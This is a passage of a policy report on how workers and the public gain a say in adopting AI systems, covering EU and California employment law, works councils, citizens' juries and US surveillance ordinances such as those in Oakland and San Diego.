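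Selection could explain some of this. In Germany, 89% of employees in workplaces with more than 500 staff have a council, compared with 9% in workplaces with 5 to 50. Large plants may have better engineers and bigger training budgets. The study compares changes over time, which removes lasting differences between plants, but large, well-run plants may also be better at installing robots. Older workers and those in routine manual jobs gained most from councils, as one would expect if the councils themselves were protecting people.

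There is very little comparable research on AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes a project on German works councils that runs until September 2028 and notes that the influence of worker voice on this kind of technology "remains largely unstudied".

The OECD's surveys, reported in Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023), are the broadest evidence so far. They covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Employers who consulted workers or their representatives about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved productivity and working conditions. But consultation may not have caused the improvements. Considerate employers may both consult more and choose systems that are easier on workers, and managers are probably keener to consult about a plan that staff will like. The same person also reported both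 the consultation and its results, so a manager proud of a project may have described both favourably.

*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of managers at 440 companies in Germany and works council members at 233 of them. Across this survey and an earlier one in 2024, 76% of managers thought AI raised productivity, compared with 62% of council members. The two groups evidently see different things, though the surveys can't show who is right. Every company surveyed had a works council, so there is no comparison group of companies without one.

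Reports that councils make staff more willing to use AI have the same weakness. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* says employees' acceptance often depends on the council's involvement. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), which advises employers, also links early involvement to higher acceptance. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack did find that acceptance had grown since 2024, but they think this may be because employees had used AI more themselves.

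### Delay and cost

Nearly every manager Freeman and Rogers interviewed named delay as a major drawback of consultation. Some opportunities are lost during consultation, as the University of California's administrators feared would happen when they negotiated with OpenAI.

Freeman and Lazear compare the choice of whether to consult to that of an American football team with 30 seconds left, which can plan one good attempt or make two hurried ones. If a planned attempt has a 50% chance of scoring and each hurried attempt has a 29% chance, planning is very slightly better, because two hurried attempts together have a 49.6% chance. So consultation can be worthwhile even if it halves the number of attempts and doesn't quite double each attempt's chance of success. But consultation is never worthwhile if the delay uses up enough attempts.

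The comparison probably understates how valuable planning is for AI. A failed pass wastes a few seconds, but a failed benefits system may stop people's payments before anyone withdraws it. Organisations also gain less from moving quickly when the product turns out to be useless. Among the companies that Krzywdzinski and Wotschack surveyed, 40 had dropped an AI application in IT after a pilot, and 21 had done so in human resources. But a free transcription tool that staff could stop using tomorrow hardly needs months of discussion, and everyone may learn more from a pilot than from a meeting.

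No study here measures how long consultation over AI takes or what opportunities are lost as a result. Both depend partly on how the parties organise the talks. The CHRO Association advises employers to negotiate about categories of AI use instead of named products, so that an agreement still applies when the tools change. It also recommends preparing the technical briefing before negotiations begin. These steps would save time without reducing anyone's rights, though a broad category could allow a later product that the staff would have opposed.

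There is better evidence on what representation costs firms overall. Harju and colleagues found no sign that Finnish firms tried to stay just below 150 employees, as they would have if representation were a heavy burden. German owners didn't put off founding corporations until after the 1994 cut-off either, although they had little warning of it. French firms do cluster below a size at which several labour rules begin, including a works council requirement, but the economists who studied this attributed it mainly to the dismissal rules.

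These results are reassuring about modest rights in firms of moderate size. They are less informative about a ten-person charity, where training one representative could take up a noticeable part of the budget, or about a right to veto each new system.

### Incumbents who block useful technology

People who already have jobs may use a voice in decisions to protect themselves from technology that would benefit everyone else. American railway unions, for example, kept firemen on diesel locomotives for decades, although their job had been to tend the fires in steam engines. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with control rights would use up a firm's assets and drive away investors.

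The German evidence contradicts this prediction, at least for minority board seats, since firms with worker directors had more capital. Findeisen and colleagues also found no sign that works councils hindered robot adoption, even though councils have much stronger rights.

In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's surveys of companies with councils, the share using AI in regular operations rose from 50% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, partly because the sample changed. In the 160 companies that took part both times, use in research and development grew from 30% to 41%, but use in human resources grew only from 16% to 17%. Councils are clearly compatible with widespread AI use. They could still have slowed it, particularly in human resources, where monitoring is a sensitive subject, but only a comparison with similar companies without councils could show whether they did.

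Incumbents can still gain at other people's expense even when automation isn't blocked. When a council helps older production workers keep their jobs, the plant may hire fewer young ones. Findeisen and colleagues found that younger workers who lost their jobs to automation usually found new ones, while older workers were more likely to stay unemployed. This makes protecting older workers easier to defend, but it doesn't help people looking for their first job.

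The more serious gap is that these studies measure outcomes for firms and their workers, but not for patients, students or customers. Freeman and Lazear's joint surplus also leaves these people out. A hospital and its staff could both be better off without a cumbersome triage tool, even if it would save patients' lives, and a council that represented the staff perfectly would help them decide against it.

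## Legal rights to notice, consultation and human review

People without a union contract or an elected committee that can block a system depend on general employment, privacy and AI law. The European Union and California have passed laws on AI at work in recent years. Some of these laws give staff rights as a group before an employer starts using a system. The employer must tell them or their representatives about the plan, and sometimes hear their views. Other laws give individuals rights after a system has contributed to a decision about them, such as the right to an explanation or a human review.

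A human review of one worker's case leaves the system in place for everyone else. But it can correct a mistake that nobody could have foreseen during a consultation, and the worker can request it without going through a representative. Workers usually need elected representatives to use collective rights, so those rights do little for staff who have none.

### The AI Act's duty to inform workers

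The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. At work, these include software that screens applicants, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour, or monitors and evaluates performance. Before using a high-risk system, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it (Article 26(7), as reproduced by SpringLex, 2024).

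The article requires notice but sets no minimum period and gives nobody a right to reply. Unless national law requires more, an employer could announce a ranking tool and start using it the same day. The employer also doesn't have to explain how the tool works or why it chose that one.

The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with most other rules on high-risk systems in employment. It cites late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. These are good reasons to give suppliers more time to test their products, but weaker reasons to delay Article 26(7). An employer can write to its staff without a technical standard, although it must know which systems count as high-risk.

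Older systems may be exempt from the duty for much longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption depends on when the supplier first sold that type and model, so an employer could install a 2026 product in 2029 and apparently owe its staff no notice under the Act. Suppliers update this kind of software often, and some updates will be big enough to end the exemption, but staff will find it hard to tell which ones. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

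Article 26(7) covers only workers. Another paragraph of the article requires organisations to tell other people, such as job applicants and students, when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. These people have no right under the Act to be told about the system while the organisation is still choosing it.

### Consultation under the 2002 directive

The AI Act leaves older consultation duties in place, as the European Commission's *Recital 92* confirms. The main one comes from Directive 2002/14/EC, a general EU law on informing and consulting employees. Each country applies it either to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20.

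The directive requires employers to inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how work is organised. The employer must give the representatives information early enough for them to study it. They then form an opinion and meet managers who have the authority to respond. The managers must answer and give reasons, and both sides must aim for an agreement. If they don't reach one, the employer may go ahead with the decision.

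The directive gives employees a formal voice and a much stronger right than Article 26(7), but it has gaps. The employer is often the first to judge whether a change is "substantial". Managers at a call centre may sincerely regard scoring software as a small upgrade to a system that already records calls, while agents see it as a new threat to their jobs. The employer may also withhold information whose release would seriously harm the business. The directive doesn't cover public administrations, so a benefits office may have no duty under it, though national law often fills this gap. In Ireland, the duty usually takes effect only when enough employees ask for it.

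How well these rules work also depends on the penalties for ignoring them. The directive requires effective penalties but leaves each country to choose them. Where the only penalty is a small fine, an employer in a hurry may prefer to pay it. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because it had started to roll them out before its employee committee had given its opinion. The committee couldn't have vetoed the tools, but the company had to wait for its opinion. French law is unusually helpful because it specifically requires consultation on new technology.

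### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's most detailed rules on algorithmic management are in the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, which covers digital labour platforms such as food-delivery and ride-hailing apps. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A courier in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until the national law exists.

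Under the directive, a platform must consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems, or to change their use substantially. The parties therefore need not argue about whether a new system changes the organisation of work enough to require consultation. The representatives must also receive detailed information before the system is in use, including what it monitors and the main factors behind its decisions.

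Workers' representatives may also choose an expert to help them. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's costs, as long as these are proportionate. This is the most direct help with technical questions that any of these laws offers. Smaller platforms, such as one with 200 couriers, can leave the cost to the representatives, who may have no budget for it.

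The directive also gives individuals rights after a decision. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Couriers who are genuinely self-employed have these rights too, but only employees' representatives have the right to be consulted.

### The European Parliament's request for a wider law

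Most call centres, hospitals and warehouses are not platforms, so their staff have none of these rights. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that no EU law covers every algorithmic management tool in conventional employment. They add that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets.

In December 2025 the European Parliament, which can't start EU legislation, asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for workplaces in general. The Commission has not yet proposed one and has instead included the subject in a planned Quality Jobs Act. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, algorithmic management is one of five priority areas, the Commission's second consultation of employers and unions ran until 28 September 2026, and the Commission hadn't confirmed whether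 it would propose one directive or several. At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano reported that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the proposal would be adopted in early December.

The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for national laws to implement it. If the Commission proposed new rights this month for employees outside platform work, those employees would get them around the end of 2031 at the same pace.

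### California's four laws

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work. The most important, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027.

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on a system's output must have a human corroborate it. If the human can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. When the employer announces the decision, it must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result. The employee may then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

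The law doesn't define "primarily". An employer that believes a supervisor's opinion counted for more than the score will send no notice, so the employee may never learn that there was a score. If she does find out and the case reaches an official or a court, the burden shifts to the employer to show that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

Corroboration may also be weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the score. A supervisor who listens to the recorded calls could catch a serious mistake, but one who only checks that the score matches the log would catch very little.

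SB 947 covers private and public employers of any size, including California State University. It will apply to the University of California only if the regents agree. A union contract can replace the law's protections if it waives them explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

The other three laws are narrower:

- SB 951 concerns mass layoffs, relocations and closures, for which California employers already have to give advance notice. When AI wholly or substantially causes the job losses by replacing or automating work, the notice must include information about this, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).
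- AB 1883 restricts surveillance that uses AI to infer workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems.
- AB 1331 generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

SB 951 gives workers notice before they lose their jobs, but usually long after the employer chose the technology. The notice may help someone look for work or help a union negotiate severance pay. Unlike rights to information or review, AB 1883 and AB 1331 ban certain practices whether or not anyone complains. But the legislature decides what to ban, and the staff of a particular workplace can't add to the list.

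In the same month Newsom also signed SB 928, which prohibits California State University from replacing faculty with AI.

### What changed after the 2025 veto

SB 947 is the second attempt at this law. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in 2025. Like SB 947, SB 7 would have banned dismissal by software alone, but it would also have required employers to tell employees and job applicants in writing that AI was helping to make employment decisions, according to the National Law Review. For most systems, employers would have had to notify employees at least 30 days before first use.

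In his veto message, quoted by HR Dive, Newsom objected that the bill "imposes unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought its restrictions could take away a useful way for employers to reward good performance. He expected upcoming rules from the state's privacy agency to address some of the problems.

The next bill dropped the advance notice and kept only notice after use, as Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) explains. This met Newsom's objection but removed the only part of SB 7 that applied before a system was in use. The legislature could have made a narrower change by exempting harmless systems and keeping advance notice for those that can lead to someone losing a job.

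The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators weakened the bill further during 2026. They replaced employees' right to a copy of the last 12 months of their data with a right to a description, and removed workers' right to sue for violations themselves. They also removed references to "deactivation", the usual word for closing a gig worker's account, from the main duties. An early ban on predicting employees' future behaviour was narrowed to a ban on predicting and punishing the exercise of legal rights.

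The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed both SB 947 and SB 951, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. The costs are real, particularly for small companies, which SB 947 does not exempt. An employer has to find out which of its programs count as automated decision systems, train reviewers and keep records. But the main costs arise only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone primarily because of a system's output, and a careful employer would check that decision anyway.

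The penalty is $500 per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a dismissal dispute. The total could be large if an employer mishandled hundreds of cases in the same way, and a civil action could also bring punitive damages and legal fees. But employees have no right to sue, so they depend on the state Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to take up their case. The penalties may therefore worry employers less than the Chamber suggested.

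### A call-centre scoring tool under both regimes

Suppose a company with call centres in Lisbon and Sacramento buys a tool that scores every call for length, use of the script and whether the customer has to ring back. The tool came onto the market in 2028. It ranks agents each week, and those who stay near the bottom get warnings and may lose their jobs. The Lisbon centre has elected employee representatives, but neither centre has a union contract that covers AI.

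In Lisbon, the tool can't legally score how cheerful the agents sound, because the AI Act bans software that infers workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. AB 1883 would probably ban the same feature in Sacramento. The rest of the tool is legal in both places.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also lets people in Lisbon see and correct their data, and it restricts decisions that software makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributed to a decision with serious effects, even if a human made the final choice.

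| When | Where | What an agent learns | What she can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company commits itself | Lisbon | Her representatives hear about the plan, if it would substantially change how work is organised | They can argue for different settings or no tool, and the company must answer with reasons |
| | Sacramento | Nothing under the four laws | Nothing |
| Before first use | Lisbon | That she will be subject to the tool, and what personal data it will collect | Nothing by herself |
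| | Sacramento | Nothing under SB 947, though the privacy agency's rules may add something | Nothing under SB 947 |
| While the tool scores her | Lisbon | Her own data, if she asks | Factual errors in the data |
| | Sacramento | Nothing under SB 947; state privacy law lets employees of larger businesses ask for their data | Factual errors, if that privacy law covers her employer |
| When she gets a warning or loses her job | Lisbon | The tool's role in the decision and the main reasons for it, if she asks and the effects are serious enough | The decision, if a review goes her way; she can demand one when the software in effect decided alone |
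| | Sacramento | That the company relied primarily on the tool, and a description of her data if she asks | Perhaps the decision, through a complaint to the Labor Commissioner |

The GDPR gives the Lisbon agent a right to human review only of decisions based solely on automated processing, so the company could defend itself by having a supervisor sign each warning. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this defence in a case about credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. The company's defence may therefore fail if the supervisor approves every warning in ten seconds.

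On dismissal, the Sacramento agent is better off in one respect, because her employer must have a human check the score before acting on it, whether or not she complains. But the law doesn't let her give the reviewer her side first or demand a second review. CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers, notes in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that remedies can include reinstatement, so she could get her job back if her complaint succeeds.

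Such cases may depend on records. Union Syndicale's *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT* describes a Spanish worker who overturned an automated dismissal in 2024 after it was traced through log data to an input error. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the AI Act will require employers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act gives workers no general right to see these logs, so a worker who wants them will probably need to use data protection law or go to court.

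The two places differ most when a fault affects many people. Suppose the tool transcribes some regional accents badly and marks down agents who have them for leaving the script. The Lisbon representatives could ask for a test on local recordings before the roll-out, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing. In Sacramento, SB 947 would give the agents their first chance to discover the problem only when one of them got a warning. Each agent would then have to contest her own case, and the company could correct every case without fixing the tool.

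### Whether any of these laws gives a say in adoption

Only the two consultation directives, not the AI Act's notice requirement or the four California laws, give workers a say in whether an employer adopts a system. The employer may still disregard their view. None of these laws lets workers refuse a system, although German law allows works councils to withhold consent to some kinds of monitoring.

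Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, called California's SB 947 and SB 951 an essential step but said there was "still a long way to go" before workers have a say in how employers implement AI. Her comments appeared in a press release from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored both laws.

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers gain no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before installation, and they want collective bargaining to cover its introduction and design. They are right about late notice to an employee acting alone, but notice is more useful to staff who can act on it, for example through representatives who can demand consultation under another law or a union that can raise the tool in its next negotiation. Thirty days' notice under SB 7 would have given non-union workers in California little power, but they would have known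 there was a decision to dispute.

Aloisi and De Stefano also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to support a general rule, and German employers are used to consultation, but the result is some evidence that consulting staff before adoption need not make the technology less useful.

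## Panels, design workshops and community ordinances

The consultation rights in EU law belong to employees and their representatives. Patients, benefit claimants and residents who drive past police cameras have nobody to exercise such rights for them. An institution that wants their views on an AI system usually holds a design workshop, convenes a panel or invites the public to a hearing. Some American cities go further and require the police to get council approval before buying surveillance technology.

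The public often doesn't know there is a system to discuss. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems.

### Participatory design and the unions behind it

In participatory design, the future users or subjects of a system help to design it. The method began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to involve workers in planning their jobs and workplaces, according to *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019). In the early 1970s the Norwegian metalworkers' union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study how computers were affecting its members' jobs. Local branches then used what they had learned in negotiations with employers.

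The best-known of these projects, UTOPIA, brought Nordic graphic workers' unions together with researchers in the early 1980s to design page-layout tools for newspapers. Typographers acted out their work with cardboard and plywood mock-ups, so they could find faults before anyone wrote the software. Pandey and Saxena report that the project produced a legal agreement backed by the unions' authority. In their view, the results mattered because the unions were independent of the employers and had power over them.

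North American designers later adopted the workshops, mostly without the unions. A hospital that invites patients to a workshop today normally chooses the participants and the topic, and it can ignore the results. The patients may therefore improve the design without having a formal voice.

### A food charity's algorithm

WeBuildAI, a research project from the late 2010s, went further than most workshops by building participants' views directly into the system. Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that need it. Somebody has to decide where each donation goes. Delivering to the nearest organisation saves the volunteer time, but a more distant one may serve poorer people.

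The researchers wanted to avoid asking people for general principles that engineers would then have to interpret. People who agree that an algorithm should be fair often disagree about how much extra driving fairness is worth. Boston had a related problem with software for setting school start times. The software's developers tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things families cared about, and the city dropped the plan after protests.

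Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a small computer model of their own views. They compared pairs of possible deliveries, and software inferred a rule from their choices. They could also write their own scoring rule and keep whichever version represented their views better. For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings using the Borda rule, which gives each recipient points based on its place in each ranking. Staff then saw the recommendations with an explanation.

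In an invented example, five models each rank three possible recipients. A recipient gets two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third.

| Whose model | Nearby pantry | Midtown shelter | Distant pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two volunteers | 2 each | 1 each | 0 |
| Two recipient organisations | 0 | 1 each | 2 each |
| One staff member | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 5 |

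The shelter wins because no model ranked it last, although only one ranked it first. But if three more volunteers with the same views took part, the nearby pantry would win by 10 points to 9. Whoever recruits the participants or decides how much each group's models count therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

When the researchers ran the finished algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Participants thought the algorithm was fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions.

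These are good results, but they come from a test on old data at a small charity that wanted to take part. Participants settled how the algorithm would weigh distance against need, a large part of its configuration, but the charity and the researchers had already chosen to build a matching algorithm. Lee and colleagues also found that the way people built their models may have influenced the views they expressed, so a model is an imperfect stand-in for the person.

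### How a citizens' jury works

A citizens' jury is a group of randomly selected people who study a question over several days or months and make recommendations. DemocracyNext, which promotes such bodies, counts more than 1,000 juries, assemblies and similar forums worldwide. It acknowledges that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale.

A hospital that wants a jury on a triage tool first agrees the question with an organiser, preferably one independent of the hospital. This matters because asking "How should we use the tool?" rules out the answer "Don't." The organiser then writes to several thousand randomly chosen households. Only a small fraction reply, so a second random draw picks jurors from the volunteers to match the population by age, sex, region and perhaps education. The jurors read briefing material and question witnesses, who should include critics as well as the supplier.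 Facilitators help them discuss the evidence, draft recommendations and vote on them. The hospital then receives a report, and its response depends on what it promised beforehand.

IPPOSI, an Irish federation of patient groups, scientists and companies, ran such a jury on AI in health care. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that 24 people, representative of the country's population, met between September and December 2024. They called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland". According to RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare*, the jury made 25 recommendations, including the creation of an independent regulator and a commissioner, and asked for the regulator in an open letter to the ministers for health and enterprise.

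The ministers had no duty to act on the letter. In March 2025 the government named eight existing bodies to enforce the EU's AI Act, including the regulator of medicines and medical devices. EU law required the government to name enforcers, so the jury can't take credit for that, and it didn't get the dedicated health regulator it had asked for. The national strategy for AI in health care followed a year later, but the official account of who contributed to it is too vague to show whether any of the jury's 25 recommendations influenced it.

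A jury that mirrors the population can also miss the people a system affects most. If 2% of people have an illness, a random group of 24 has about a 62% chance of including none of them. An institution could avoid this by drawing jurors from its own patients or claimants, or by reserving places for the groups at greatest risk.

Some organisers say in advance how they will use the results. Between November 2025 and March 2026, about 100 Cambridgeshire residents discussed AI in local government, including its use in social care, homelessness prevention and council call centres. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, planned to use their views to help set criteria for choosing future research projects. This is a more specific use than a letter to a minister, but it lets residents influence what researchers study, not what councils buy.

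Panels can also oppose new infrastructure. The National Youth Council of Ireland's *NYCI AI Youth Juries Report* (2026) describes six juries, with 48 young members in total, that wanted to keep the country's moratorium on new data centres until strong environmental safeguards were in place.

### The charge that participation changes nothing

Fewer than one in three respondents to a 2023 survey thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*.

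*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws on published research and interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners about what participation meant in practice. According to Pandey and Saxena's summary, the review covered more than 80 papers, and most of the projects were consultative. They gathered information from people, or asked somebody else to speak for them, without giving them power over the outcome. Few of these people would have had even a right to be heard, so this kind of consultation is weaker than the legal consultation that European employees get.

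The review shows that researchers who believed in participation, and had time for it, rarely gave participants any authority. It covers what researchers chose to publish up to 2023, much of it about building systems, so it can't show what share of hospitals or councils listen to people before adopting an AI system. A project that only consults people may still change a design considerably.

Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies filter out demands not to deploy AI because of how they keep records. Agencies must account for what they do but can only account for what they have recorded, and they decide in advance what to record, such as attendance or comments on accuracy and data security. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap and don't think it requires bad faith.

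Their 22 documents include contracts, evaluations, ordinances and hearing records from Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. For each one they noted whose voices appeared, what words officials used for public comments and for their own decisions, and where the comments were placed. They also looked for demands that appeared in community groups' documents but not in the official ones.

### Allegheny County's meetings about its screening tool

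Allegheny County asked suppliers for proposals in 2014 and introduced its child-welfare screening tool in August 2016. It commissioned an outside ethical review and later evaluations, and considered the process a model of responsible practice. Caseworkers' judgement has since reduced the racial gap that the score alone would have produced, but families had no comparable influence.

In its public account, the county says it sought the community's views at various meetings, six of them specifically about this project. Three early meetings were for "key external stakeholders". The process evaluation lists caseworkers, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. In the documents Pandey and Saxena read, families appear only as people whose data the tool uses.

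The meeting records are mostly about data. People asked whether the tool would collect or share anything new about families, and presenters answered that it used only what the county already held. The ethical reviewers concentrated on accuracy and found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument. Neither the meetings nor the ethical review addressed the objection that a score built on records of public service use treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Making the score more accurate doesn't resolve this objection, because wealthier families have fewer such records regardless of how they treat their children.

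Advocacy groups may have raised the point at a meeting without anyone writing it down. Pandey and Saxena support the point by citing research with affected families that appeared in 2019, three years after the launch, so the earliest documents could hardly have responded to it. But the county could have invited parents before it chose a supplier, and nothing in these documents suggests that it did.

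### Detroit's hearings on facial recognition

Under Detroit's Project Green Light, businesses install cameras that the police can watch live. In 2017 the police signed a contract for facial recognition software without public input or a council vote. Civil rights groups then opposed it for years and had spoken at several hearings by the time the council considered extending the contract in September 2020.

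Activist Tawana Petty told the council that Detroit was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Council member James Tate explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool for getting justice. The council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as a preference and then outweighed it with another preference.

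This reading is a little unfair to Tate, since victims of crime are also affected and an elected council has to choose between residents who disagree. The groups have a better complaint about 2017, when no elected official had voted on the software. By 2020 the police had been using it for three years, so refusing it meant taking it away from them.

The opposition also had some effect. The police policy adopted in 2019 banned facial recognition on live video and limited searches to serious crimes. In 2021 the council passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. But the ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", and Petty objected that the police would define these themselves and the council would approve them in closed session.

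### Oakland's surveillance ordinance

Oakland's surveillance rules began when residents organised against a planned surveillance centre for the port and the city. In January 2016 the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission. A later ordinance bars city agencies from acquiring surveillance technology until the commission has given advice and the council has approved the purchase. The council must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are protected. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed similar laws, many based on a model called Community Control Over Police Surveillance.

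Pandey and Saxena think Oakland partly escaped the trap for four reasons:

- The law made a refusal possible before any particular purchase came up.
- The commission is independent of the police.
- The police have to show that a technology is worth having, and opponents don't have to prove that it is harmful.
- Agencies must report every year on how they have used it.

The escape was only partial because the police didn't always comply. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had withheld documents the commission asked for. The commission has nine volunteer seats and had no full-time staff to pursue such requests. Two seats were vacant in September 2025, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025).

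The documents Pandey and Saxena studied stop in 2024, and a larger test came afterwards. Oakland police wanted a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras read licence plates and feed a searchable database. The contract would cover 290 plate readers already in use and 40 new cameras that can turn and zoom. Gokhale (2025) reports in *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* that the commission voted 4–2 against the plan in October 2025 and a council committee split 2–2 in November. In December the full council heard 145 speakers and approved the contract 7–1, adding stricter limits on sharing data outside California and requiring five independent audits.

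The commission's "no" was advice, and the council could overrule it. The model law has "community control" in its name, but the commission doesn't have that control. The ordinance moves the final decision from the police to elected politicians. That matters to residents who can vote, but some of the people most afraid of the cameras were immigrants who can't.

The council may also have done what many residents wanted. KTVU's *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate* reports that about 200 people signed up to speak at the November committee meeting and that residents were split. At the December meeting, one Vietnamese immigrant argued that the cameras protected immigrants' businesses from robbery. Flock Safety's own account, *Oakland City Council Votes to Continue Contract with Flock*, credits technology "shaped through public input", but its summary of the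 result omits the commission's vote, which suggests that a company can use a hearing as an endorsement even when the expert panel said no.

*What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026) reports that by late August 2026 the city still hadn't signed the approved contract, and nobody had publicly explained why. The plate readers kept running, probably under an older agreement with the state highway patrol, but the promised additions hadn't arrived. The article also says residents learned from the ordinance's annual report that in 2025 the cameras recorded licence plates hundreds of millions of times, and that dozens of other agencies could search the results. Without the reporting requirement, residents would probably have had to sue or file records requests to find this out.

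### Whether official records leave out refusals

The comments that the City of Oakland published for the November committee include one from a resident who asks members to "vote NO" on any police policy or contract involving Flock's technology. The city also published a December comment in which another resident asked why the council was ignoring the commission's rejection. These comments contradict the strongest version of Pandey and Saxena's claim that the demands most likely to limit an institution's power are missing from every official record.

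The city kept the comments that opposed the system outright, and officials could read them, but the city didn't have to answer each one, and council members could vote without reading any. An agency that answers detailed suggestions but only stores refusals will improve the system's settings without seriously discussing whether to have the system at all.

Documents are much better evidence of what officials chose to write down than of what they considered, since a manager may drop a feature after an angry meeting and never say why. Interviews could help, although officials have an obvious interest in saying they listened. Deciding that something is "absent" also takes judgement. Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled disagreements by discussion, and they accept that others should test the method on more documents and report how often coders agree.

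The study was also unlikely to find cases where residents successfully refused a technology, because all three agencies it examined went ahead and used it. A county that residents had persuaded to abandon a screening tool at the proposal stage could not have been one of the three.

On 16 November 2026, San Diego's city council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to stop the police from using Flock's licence-plate readers. The city has a surveillance ordinance, under which the council reviews the police department's technologies every year. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that three members who had supported the readers in 2025 changed their minds. Two did so after learning that the police had used the system to track an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The police said their policy allowed such uses.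 The council kept dozens of other surveillance technologies.

Around 2016, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors that would report on traffic and parking. The police didn't realise for more than a year that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. In 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes. Residents objected, and the network was switched off in 2020. This account comes from a San Diego Union-Tribune article that PANA reposted as *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). PANA works with immigrants and refugees and belongs to the coalition that fought both the streetlights and the Flock system. A consultation about parking couldn't have dealt with police uses that the police themselves hadn't thought of, which is a strong argument for reviewing systems every year.

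It is hard to say how much of the 2026 result was due to the ordinance. A scandal, a national backlash against Flock and fear of federal immigration enforcement may also have contributed. Opponents had also sued the city weeks earlier, as Voice of San Diego's *Activists Sue City to Block Flock* (2026) reports. But the annual review required the council to vote on the technology again, and the council president brought that vote forward from December when the news broke. In a city without such a rule, the contract could have continued until somebody chose to raise it.

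Pandey and Saxena say that a well-designed workshop would refute their view if it made a public agency accountable for an AI system without outside legal authority. San Diego's council had that authority, so its case doesn't refute them. It supports their view of what works, while showing that a demand to stop using a system can get through an official process.

### Thresholds, payment and binding records

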